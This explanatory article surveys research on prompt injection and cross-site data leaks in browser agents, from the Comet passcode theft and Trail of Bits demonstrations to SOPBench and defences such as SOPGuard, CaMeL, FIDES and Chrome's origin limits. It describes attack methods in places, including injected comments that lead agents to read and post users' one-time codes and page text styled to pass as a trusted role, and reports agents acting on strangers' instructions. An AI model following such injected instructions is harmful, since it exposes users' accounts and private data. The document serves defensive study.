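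A user can't judge how safe an agent will be from a score for the model it is built on. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's safety depends on the model and how much on the harness, the software that shows the model web pages and carries out its actions. They combined six open-source harnesses with seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer the latest.

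The researchers tested each combination on 505 attack tasks. In 160 of them, the user asked for something harmful, 158 were prompt injection tasks, and 187 used deceptive page design, such as misleading pop-ups. The test pages recorded what the agent clicked or typed, so the researchers didn't have to rely on each harness's logs.

An agent can also avoid a harmful action because it is too clumsy to carry it out. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task that required the same steps. If the agent failed at both, they left that attack out of the results. The attack success rate is therefore

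successful attacks ÷ (all attacks − attacks left out for lack of ability).

Overall, 32.55% of the attacks succeeded, and the rate for prompt injection was 33.54%. The next table shows how much the averages varied across harnesses and models.

| Type of attack | Across the six harnesses | Across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 8–43% | 3–58% |
| Prompt injection | 8–49% | 28–38% |
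| Deceptive page design | 23–54% | 23–47% |

In a statistical model of all the results, the harness, the model and the particular combination of the two each had a significant effect. The choice of model mattered far more to whether an agent refused a harmful user than to whether it fell for prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out only 3% of the harmful requests but 36% of the prompt injections, a higher injection rate than that of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach a model to work out who is making them.

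A more capable harness isn't necessarily safer either. Version 1.0 of a harness called Skyvern had the lowest rate for prompt injection, at 8%, but version 2.0, the most capable of the six, had a rate of 40%.

Some of the tasks behind the prompt injection figures contained no injected text. Wu and colleagues included them to see whether agents would take the unsafe action anyway. In one harness, SeeAct, agents did so in 50% of these tasks, compared with 49% of the tasks with injected text. For example, an agent choosing a course might fill in a credit card field just because it was on the form. The 33.54% therefore includes agents that were careless as well as agents that followed injected instructions. A model that attributed every instruction correctly could still make the first kind of mistake, because no instruction causes it.

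Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents with their standard models. Claude Computer Use had a prompt injection rate of 17% and Gemini Computer Use had a rate of 14%, both well below the average for the open-source harnesses. Because the researchers couldn't swap the models, these results don't show whether the models or the harnesses account for the lower rates. Experiments with individual features of the open-source harnesses suggested that filtering what the model sees on a page and keeping its plan tied to the user's goal both help.

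### Source or style

When a model follows a stranger's instruction, it may have failed to identify the source, or it may have identified the source but not applied the rule. Ye and colleagues examined models' internals to find out which.

They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state as it processes each piece of text. To train the probes, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its replies. Since the passages were identical, a probe could learn only how the markers affected the model's internal state. It could then estimate which role the model was treating new text as.

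The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct markers, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all the markers removed, the average was 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside user markers, which conflicted with the style of the reasoning. This had almost no effect, and the probes still gave the same passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being the user's words.

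Ye and colleagues found the same effect with the user and tool roles, which matter most to an agent. In three of the models they tested, text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output registered as the user's with a probability of 79 to 88%. A web page that sounded like the user would therefore largely register as the user's own text. They call this role confusion.

A probe shows what information is present in a model's internal state, but it doesn't prove that the model acts on that information. Two results make it more likely that the model does. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probes found the least confusion and 70% when they found the most. When the researchers reworded some injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of a trusted role, the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%.

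These experiments used models that OpenAI has since replaced, and newer training may have strengthened the markers' influence. Checking this would require repeating the probe tests on newer models, because a model could score better on an attack benchmark for other reasons. The probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

### What better training can achieve

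Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to resist prompt injection. It can recognise that a passage came from a web page, which should work however the passage is worded, or it can recognise that the passage resembles an attack from its training, which won't help against an unfamiliar attack. They argue that current defences mostly rely on the second, and cite research in which human testers and attacks that adapt to a defence often reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

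OpenAI's results give some reason to be more optimistic. GPT-5 Mini-R improved on kinds of conflict that weren't in its training, which would be surprising if it had only memorised attacks. It also stopped refusing harmless requests in OpenAI's test, so its extra resistance to attacks didn't come from being generally unhelpful. A system like GPT-Red can keep producing new attacks to train on, which should leave fewer unfamiliar ones for outsiders to find.

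Better training helps most users. If a model resists 97% of attacks and its predecessor resisted 80%, far fewer people will have their data stolen by someone who posts the same malicious note on thousands of pages. Better training also leaves fewer attacks for the other defences to stop.

But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

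1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2.87%, the rate that GPT-6 Sol's score implies, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds passes 50% after 24 attempts and reaches about 95% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that resists one note may resist all similar ones. But an attacker can drop the approaches that fail and build on those that work, which makes the odds worse than the formula suggests. An agent that can approve payments or share invoices therefore needs some limit that holds even when the model is wrong, such as a record of sources that the surrounding software keeps.

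Browsers have a limit like this for uploaded files, because they normally use a file's media type, not its contents, to decide whether it can run as a program. A model has to judge a note's status partly from the note's contents, much like the browsers that guessed a file's type from what was in it.

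## What happens to the same-origin policy when an agent reads across sites?

An agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in or added agent, still enforces the same-origin policy, and a page's wording doesn't affect how the browser compares two origins. But the policy governs what one page's scripts can do to another page, and the agent isn't one of those scripts. So it can read a page from one origin and type what it has read into a page from another.

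### Reading one page and writing to another

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "source page" for the page that data comes from and "sink page" for the page that receives it. A browser normally lets a script on the sink page read data from the source page only if both have the same origin.

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to check an invoice in the accounting service and then post a question on the supplier's page. The agent reads the invoice using the manager's login, and the text stays in its prompt. It then opens the supplier's page, where a stranger's note leads it to include the invoice details in the question. No script on the supplier's page has read anything from the accounting service, so the browser never compares the two origins. Checks against cross-site request forgery don't help either, because the supplier's own page sends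 the question.

People carry data between sites in the same way when they copy and paste. Browsers allow this because the user has chosen to do it. Wang and colleagues don't count it as a violation, a term they use for flows that software carries out without the user's authorisation. The browser can't easily tell such flows from the user's own copying and pasting when the software is an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf.

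Chrome keeps different sites in separate processes, but an agent that reads several sites brings their text back together in one prompt.

### A passcode taken through Comet

Researchers at Brave, a browser company with its own AI assistant, found an early case in Perplexity's Comet browser. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post. An attacker had left instructions in a comment on the post. With no further action from the user, Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, read a one-time passcode in the user's Gmail, and posted both on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

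Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the same-origin policy was "effectively useless" against an attack like this, because the agent has the user's full privileges on every site where the user is logged in. The policy still kept the scripts on Reddit and Gmail apart, but the attack didn't need a script.

The flaw was also hard to fix. Brave reported it on 25 July 2025, and the fix Perplexity introduced two days later turned out to be incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the problem was gone, so Brave published its account on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

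Brave competes with Perplexity, but an audit that Perplexity paid for found a similar weakness. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it tested the browser before launch and found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Perplexity has published an account of how it addressed those findings.

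### Four trust zones

The same company published a more general account in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones, which are areas that should exchange data only under control:

- **Chat context:** the conversation and the software that runs the agent loop on the user's computer.
- **Third-party servers:** usually the model itself, which another company runs.
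- **Browsing origins:** the sites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and files.

The same-origin policy protects browsing origins from each other, but it doesn't cover the chat context, which can receive data from all of them. Trail of Bits names four ways data can wrongly cross between zones and demonstrates attacks that use them.

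| Violation | What crosses | An effect Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent gives the user false information |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads data from a site where the user is logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a site | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
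| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent sends details from the conversation to an attacker |

An attacker who can cause only the first violation can mislead the user. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker steal the conversation, and adding CTX_IN extends the theft to the user's accounts. The attack that logs the user in to the attacker's account has the same effect as the login CSRF attack Barth and colleagues described in 2008, except that the victim's agent carries it out.

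In one demonstration, a stranger sent the user an Instagram direct message containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed them and took contact names or parts of other messages. It could send these to the attacker through Instagram's own chat, so the whole attack could take place within one origin, where a rule that only compared origins would not stop it.

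Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to cover the agent. The browser would list the origins of everything in the conversation. The agent could send requests freely if the list were empty, and only to the listed origin if there were one. If there were more than one, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. This rule would have stopped the manager's invoice details from reaching the supplier's page, but it would also stop the agent from posting an innocent question there after checking an invoice.

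Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it attacked because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. Its demonstrations are good evidence that real products had these weaknesses, but readers can't tell which products had them or whether anyone has fixed them.

### Seven products

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet in late January and early February 2026. They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode, which lets it act on pages. Claude for Chrome is an extension that users add to Chrome, whereas the browser makers built in the other agents.

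The questions fell into three groups. The first was about what the agent could read, such as frames and tabs from other origins, hidden parts of a page, and pages the site had personalised for the user. The second was about what the user had typed and whether the agent could act on the page. The third was about whether the agent carried information from one conversation or tab to another.

To answer them, the researchers built small pages in which a fictional person called Alice mentions animals she likes. A page might mention cats while a frame inside it, from another origin, mentions horses. They asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They recorded a "yes" if the agent showed the behavior they were testing for at least once. If it didn't, they tried at least three more times, each in a new conversation.

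The table gives the results that matter most for moving data between origins.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks | Follows a page's instructions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, without agent mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
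| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Browser makers hadn't agreed on a rule. Copilot ignored frames, even those from the page's own origin, but it was the only agent that freely read tabs from other origins. Comet read frames but didn't freely read those tabs. Every agent saw pages as the user saw them, including personalised content, so it could read private pages as easily as public ones. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could even read a password that the page showed only as dots.

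Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts in a page, including inside frames from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered this the most dangerous ability they found, because a script can do nearly anything the page can.

The products also changed quickly. Gemini couldn't type into pages when the research began, but in late January Google released Auto Browse, a feature that let it.

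In the test shown in the last column, the user told the agent to do whatever the page said, and the page asked it to fill in two boxes. An agent that complied was following its user, who had delegated authority to the page. The test measured whether an agent would act on text from a page at all, which is a weaker finding than showing that it would fall for a stranger's instruction.

### One demonstration and three sets of preconditions

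To steal data from another origin in this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads content from both origins, can send data out, and follows the attacker's instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that one product, Atlas in agent mode, met all three conditions. When they asked it to summarise a page that contained a frame from another origin, the outer page received the frame's contents. They also made the attack work in reverse, so that the frame received the outer page's contents.

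The second direction is more worrying on today's web. A frame seldom contains anything private that the outer page could obtain, because of limits on framing and cookies like those that prevent clickjacking. But many ordinary pages contain advertisements in frames. If an agent reads a page of private email with a malicious advertisement in it, the advertisement's owner could receive the email.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, meaning their agents could read frames from other origins and type text into pages. The researchers didn't find a working injection for any of them, though they weren't aiming to find sophisticated ones. They did get Claude for Chrome to follow an instruction in a frame from another origin and change the outer page, but only after the user confirmed the action. These three results therefore show only what an attacker could do after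 getting past the model's defences.

For the same reason, a "no" in the table may mean that the agent had no way to do something or that its model refused, and the tests usually couldn't distinguish the two. Firefox was the clearest case of a real limit, because the message it sent to the model, which the user could see, contained the outer page's text and nothing from the frames. Atlas without agent mode was less clear. In early tests it sometimes included a frame's text in its summaries, but later it consistently didn't. If the model was receiving that text and leaving it out, a better-written injection might change that.

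In products like Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue, the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers had used a simplified injection on a page they built themselves, but they were testing whether anything else would stop the data once the agent had followed the page's instructions, and nothing in Atlas did. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond.

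Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts. The researchers rated its Edge browser among the safer products, along with Brave and Firefox, though they also reported that Edge has unusual access to tabs. They recommend in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In an FAQ last updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner only advise caution, and they warn about Claude for Chrome in particular.

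### Measuring how often data crosses

A list of abilities doesn't show how often an agent will misuse them. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced SOPBench, a set of tests that measures this. Each test with an attacker goes as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a source page, which requires it to handle private information.
2. The user then asks for an ordinary task on a sink page from another origin, such as replying to a comment.
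3. The sink page contains an attacker's text, which tries to make the agent write the private information there.
4. The researchers check what the agent wrote.

The tests paired ten kinds of source page, including banking, email and pharmacy pages, with five kinds of sink page, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for a total of 50 combinations. Most of the pages were synthetic, so the tests exposed no real person's data.

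The five browsers were VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, which are open source, and the commercial products Comet and Atlas. The researchers tested six models in total. They ran the open-source browsers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, o3 and GPT-5.4, Comet with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas with GPT-5.5. They ran each combination 100 times with each model on each open-source browser, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, because a person had to operate those two by hand.

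A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker asked for. Partial leaks and paraphrases didn't count, so the rates may understate how often the agent leaked private information.

The next table gives each browser's lowest and highest rates across the combinations. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand in one set of tests, and in the other a language model repeatedly revised them based on the agent's responses.

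| Browser | Runs per combination and model | Handwritten attacks | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 100 | 17–100% | 55–100% |
| SeeAct | 100 | 22–100% | 73–100% |
| BrowserOS | 100 | 3–100% | 31–100% |
| Comet | 3 | 0 of 3 to 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Atlas | 3 | 0 of 3 to 3 of 3 | Not tested |

The ranges are wide partly because the leak rate depended heavily on the sink page. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data to the Reddit pages in 3 to 42% of runs, depending on the source, but to Google Forms in 81 to 100%. Forms normally ask for information, so a request for private details may look like part of the task. The attacker could also control the whole form, but on Reddit could only post.

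With revised attacks, the same browser and model leaked data on the Reddit pages in 31 to 73% of runs, so those pages gave much less protection than they had seemed to. A developer who tested only the handwritten attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

BrowserOS did somewhat better overall than the older SeeAct. With GPT-5.4-mini and handwritten attacks, the attack success rate was above 80% in 32 of the 50 combinations for SeeAct and 21 for BrowserOS. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer browsers have stronger safety measures, and note that BrowserOS gives its model a warning about prompt injection. They also tested BrowserOS on a small set of saved copies of real pages, where attacks succeeded 40 to 100% of the time, so the high rates don't seem to come only from unrealistic pages.

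The tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the researchers matched each attack to the information the user had just handled on the source page. A stranger who leaves a comment on Reddit usually won't know whether the next reader has come from a bank or a pharmacy.

### What three runs can show

Three runs say very little about any one combination. If an agent leaked data half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing no leaks in three runs, and the same chance of seeing three. For a true rate *p*, the chance of no leaks is

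(1 − *p*)³.

An agent that leaks in 63% of runs still has about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in three runs. Comet's result of 0 of 3 is therefore compatible with leaking more than half the time, and a result of 3 of 3 is compatible with leaking less than half the time. With 100 runs, the usual margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.

Across all combinations, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals are strong evidence that both products leaked data often under this attack. They are too rough to rank the products or models, or to establish that, for example, pharmacy data is safer than banking data.

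### The 100% rate without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also report that all three models they tried in BrowserOS had a violation rate of 100% even with no attacker. This figure is easy to misread.

This result comes from one design, in which the researchers put a source page in a frame inside a sink page from another origin. The user then asked the agent to do something like summarize the whole page in a text box on that page. The agent read everything it could see, including the frame, and wrote the summary where the user had told it to, so data from one origin reached another in every run.

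The agent did what the user asked, but the user may not have known that part of the page belonged to someone else, because people usually can't see where one origin ends and another begins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a user who asks for a summary may expect it to include content in frames. The same-origin policy would stop a script from reading frames from another origin, but an agent that includes them in a summary may not always be acting against the user's wishes.

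When the agent instead visited the source and sink pages one after the other, with no attacker's text, the researchers saw no violations. So the 100% rate means that this agent made no distinction between a page and the frames inside it, not that agents constantly leak data from one site to the next. This is still a problem, because filters that look for prompt injection can't catch a leak that happens without it. It is one reason Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that labels data by origin.

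### Comet's refusals and later leaks

The two academic studies seem to have conflicting results for Comet. In the Roesner and Kohlbrenner tests, Comet refused to follow instructions on a page even when the user told it to. In SOPBench, it followed an attacker's instructions in about two-thirds of runs.

Wang and colleagues tested later versions, chose the models themselves, and wrote attacks to fit the context of each page, whereas Roesner and Kohlbrenner used one simple and obvious instruction. The results don't show which difference mattered most, but they support the earlier warning that a refusal doesn't prove an agent can't do something. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX had similar success that June, bypassing the guardrails of AI browsers including Comet and Atlas.

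The studies also looked at different routes by which data can move between origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack took data from a frame on the screen. SOPBench used data still in the conversation from an earlier page. In Brave's demonstration, the agent fetched data from sites the user hadn't asked it to visit. Keeping an agent away from other sites' frames would block the first route but leave the other two open. Chrome's designers have tried to narrow the third by limiting which origins the agent can use for a task.

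For a company choosing a product, the Washington study is the better guide to what each agent could reach in early 2026. SOPBench better shows how reliably an attack works once private data is in the conversation, but its most precise figures are for open-source browsers that fewer people use. Neither estimates how likely an ordinary user is to lose data, which also depends on how many attackers try and which pages people visit.

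### After Atlas

Atlas, the only product with a complete demonstration in the Washington study, no longer exists in the form the researchers tested. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and moved its agentic features into the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, by Brave's Sahib, had credited OpenAI with building several of Brave's security recommendations into Atlas.

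The new app still has the abilities that made the question important. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers where agents can work remotely. A remote browser could keep an agent away from the logins on the user's own computer, unless the user also logs in on the remote browser. But 9to5Mac reports that for tasks that need an existing login or open tabs, OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension, which works in the user's existing browser.

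OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that a website can offer tools directly to the agent, and that each tool works only on the page that provides it. ChatGPT itself can still work across tabs, so this limit alone wouldn't stop the agent from reading an invoice in one tab and typing its contents into another.

Neither study covered this app, which came out after both. Other kinds of agent software have also begun to include browsers. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers found flaws in the browsers of five popular coding tools, including Codex and Claude Desktop. These flaws could let a malicious page steal a programmer's credentials and reach files on the programmer's computer.

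## Can the system around the model keep track of where data came from?

A browser can identify the origin of every page it gives an agent. Once a page's text is in the prompt, the agent's software usually keeps no record of where each sentence came from. Software outside the model could keep that record and check it before the agent acts. Some early browsers tried something similar with scripts.

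### Taint tracking in early browsers

Taint tracking means labelling data when it enters a program and passing the label on to anything the program makes from it. Netscape's abandoned scheme for following private data between scripts was an early example. Barth writes in RFC 6454 that some browsers had tried taint tracking and exfiltration prevention (stopping private data from leaving), but these "proved difficult to implement at the time". He gives no reasons, but research on tracking information suggests a likely one.

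A tracker can easily follow copied data. If a script copies an account balance into a message, the tracker gives the message the balance's label. But a script can also reveal information about the balance without copying it, which is called an implicit flow. For instance, the script might change one word of the message only if the balance is above $10,000. Anyone who knows the script can then tell from the message whether the balance is above that amount.

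The tracker could label everything the script changes after checking the balance, but it would still miss some leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a classic version of this problem in *The LLMbda Calculus*. If the balance is low, the script skips the change, so the tracker never labels the word, but the unchanged word still reveals that the balance is low. To catch this, the tracker would have to account for code that never ran.

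Stricter rules quickly become unworkable. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) judge that blocking every implicit flow would essentially forbid a program from writing anything public once it had read anything secret. Like many earlier systems, theirs tracks only direct flows.

The same-origin policy avoids the problem by comparing addresses instead of following data. That isn't enough for an agent, which has to read from several sites to be useful. Tracking data is also harder with a language model than with a script, because the model computes each word from everything in the prompt and nobody can tell precisely which parts affected it.

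### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google's design for Chrome limits which sites an agent can use for a task, so the browser doesn't have to follow each piece of data. As Parker described it in December 2025, Chrome keeps two lists for each session:

- **Read-only origins:** The agent may read these pages but not act on them.
- **Read-writable origins:** The agent may also click and type on these pages.

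An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a shop needs to read the first site but act only on the second. The model that plans the agent's actions can propose origins, but a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never sees page content, so text a stranger leaves on a page can't influence it directly. Chrome also hides frames from the model if their origins aren't on the lists.

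Moving to a new page needs its own checks. If the planner tries to open an origin that isn't on the lists, another model first judges whether the origin is relevant. Chrome runs the same check when a page moves to a new origin by itself. A web address can also carry stolen information to whoever receives the request, so when the model writes an address, Chrome allows only known, public ones.

The second part of the design is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives information about the action but no unfiltered page content. If it rejects an action, the planner tries again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

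Parker writes that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". An attacker could still try to reach it indirectly, because the actions it reviews come from a planner that has read the page. The critic also has less context than the planner, so it may miss a harmful action that looks like a normal part of the task.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable origins. This version limits where an agent can act but doesn't separately limit what it can read. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that auto browse, the feature these protections were for, launched on 28 January. In tests around that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other origins. This is consistent with the read-only list being missing, but users can also choose to share pages with Gemini,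 so the tests don't prove that it was.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, described the critic and the origin limits as protections for auto browse but did not specify whether the read-only list was in use. Companies that pay for Chrome's business version can now apply their data-loss rules to agents, for example to block transfers of financial data. Chrome's history marks the pages an agent opened in the background. Neither Google post gives figures for how many attacks the critic or the origin limits stop.

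### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to follow the data itself. They added it to BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers they had tested with SOPBench. It works in four steps:

1. **Label on reading.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin.
2. **Pass labels on.** When the agent writes something based on that text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard stores the result with the origins of the text it came from.
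3. **Compare on writing.** When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the origins of the text with the origin of the page.
4. **Ask the user.** If any origin differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

For the second step, suppose the agent makes a new piece of text *d* from earlier pieces. If *J* is the set of pieces it used, and *O*(*j*) is the set of origins of piece *j*, then the origins of the new text are the union

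*O*(*d*) = ⋃ *O*(*j*), for all *j* in *J*.

The difficulty is working out *J*. A cautious system can assume that the agent used everything it has read so far. SOPGuard instead tries to infer which pieces the agent used.

Suppose an agent reads a user's balance at `https://bank.example` and then a thread about bicycle repairs at `https://forum.example`. The user asks it to reply to the thread. The table shows what happens under each approach if the inference is correct.

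| What the reply is based on | Cautious labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the thread | Bank and forum, so it asks the user | Forum, so it posts the reply |
| Only the balance | Bank and forum, so it asks the user | Bank, so it asks the user |
| Both | Bank and forum, so it asks the user | Bank and forum, so it asks the user |

The cautious approach would interrupt the user over every forum reply for the rest of the session, and people who see that many needless warnings are likely to stop reading them. Inferring where the data came from avoids this, but SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to do it, and that model's context also contains whatever a stranger wrote on the page. If the model wrongly labels a reply containing the balance as coming only from the thread, SOPGuard lets the agent post it without a warning.

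Wang and colleagues measured how often the model gets the labels right. They had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and then produce a chain of three results, each of which could build on the last. People worked out the correct set of origins, *O*, for each result, and the researchers compared it with the model's set, *O*′, using

|*O* ∩ *O*′| ÷ |*O* ∪ *O*′|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 for every number of origins, and GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight. The cautious approach scored much lower. The average treats all errors alike, however. An extra label causes at most an unnecessary warning, whereas a missing one can let private data out.

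SOPGuard reduced BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without an attacker, so it caught every forbidden transfer in those tests. The rate doesn't show whether users would have stopped every leak, because Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation once a user approves it, even if an attacker tricked the user into clicking "Approve".

SOPGuard didn't noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness. On three public benchmarks, average scores with and without it differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On harmless tasks from SOPBench, the agent scored 1 both with and without SOPGuard. SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79%, and its extra calls to the model cost money.

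The researchers then attacked the labelling, using page text designed to make the model treat that page as the only source of whatever it wrote. In 100 sampled tests, handwritten attacks barely raised the violation rate. Attacks that a language model kept revising raised it slightly but took many more attempts. An attack succeeds only if the model both writes the private data and mislabels it. If the agent copies the data exactly, SOPGuard may find it in the database and reuse its label without using the model.

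These are good results, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. Under Chrome's site isolation, a compromised page can't change the browser's record of which site it belongs to, whereas SOPGuard relies on the model under attack to help record where data came from.

SOPGuard doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop a leak. An alternative is to search each page for injected text, but none of the five detectors the researchers tested was reliable. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the attacks but also flagged 6 to 44% of clean pages, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64% of the attacks.

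### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
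3. If a step needs information from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter tags each piece of information with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

The tags matter because an attacker could still tamper with the data a correct plan uses. Suppose the office manager asks the agent to send an order to the email address on the supplier's page. The stranger's note can't add a step to the plan, but it might cause the quarantined model to extract the stranger's address instead of the supplier's. The tag records that the address came from a web page, so a policy can block the agent from sending the order there.

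CaMeL resembles the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection more than markers in a prompt do, because its planner never receives the outside text.

But this means the planner has to write its program before it sees the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, found that the planner needed a description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. Ordinary agents can work out the format from the output itself. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job, and CaMeL's original evaluation needed them too.

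Several later evaluations used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for the benchmark, CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks, whichever of the five models it used. But it completed only about 26 to 53% of tasks when there was no attack, depending on the model.

Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also found two gaps in its tracking. One is the skipped-code problem that affects taint tracking in general. The other is that the tracking doesn't cover the software that can rerun a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret little by little.

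CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label that restricts where its information can flow. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that information can get around these restrictions only through whether a program finishes or through exemptions the programmer writes explicitly. An agent they built in this language did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, even though the agent's checks were always on. It also resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. CaMeL's loss of usefulness may therefore be partly due to its particular design.

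### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives the planner more freedom to look at outside data but restricts what it can do afterwards. FIDES uses information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data can affect anything important. Each piece of data has labels for whether it is trusted and who may read it.

Anything the agent makes from untrusted data is also untrusted. For the other label, only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result:

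readers(*x* and *y* together) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES then applies two main rules:

- **Trusted action:** The agent may take an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

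Under the first rule alone, an agent that opened one email from a stranger could then do very little. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening the variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the planner has to decide whether reading the text is worth losing the ability to act on its own.

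A middle course is to limit what the quarantined model can return. If the user wants the agent to check for meeting requests, the quarantined model can read the emails and return only "yes" or "no". That answer is too short to contain a stranger's instructions, so the policy may let the planner see it and still create a calendar entry. The stranger can influence the answer, but can't use it to request something else.

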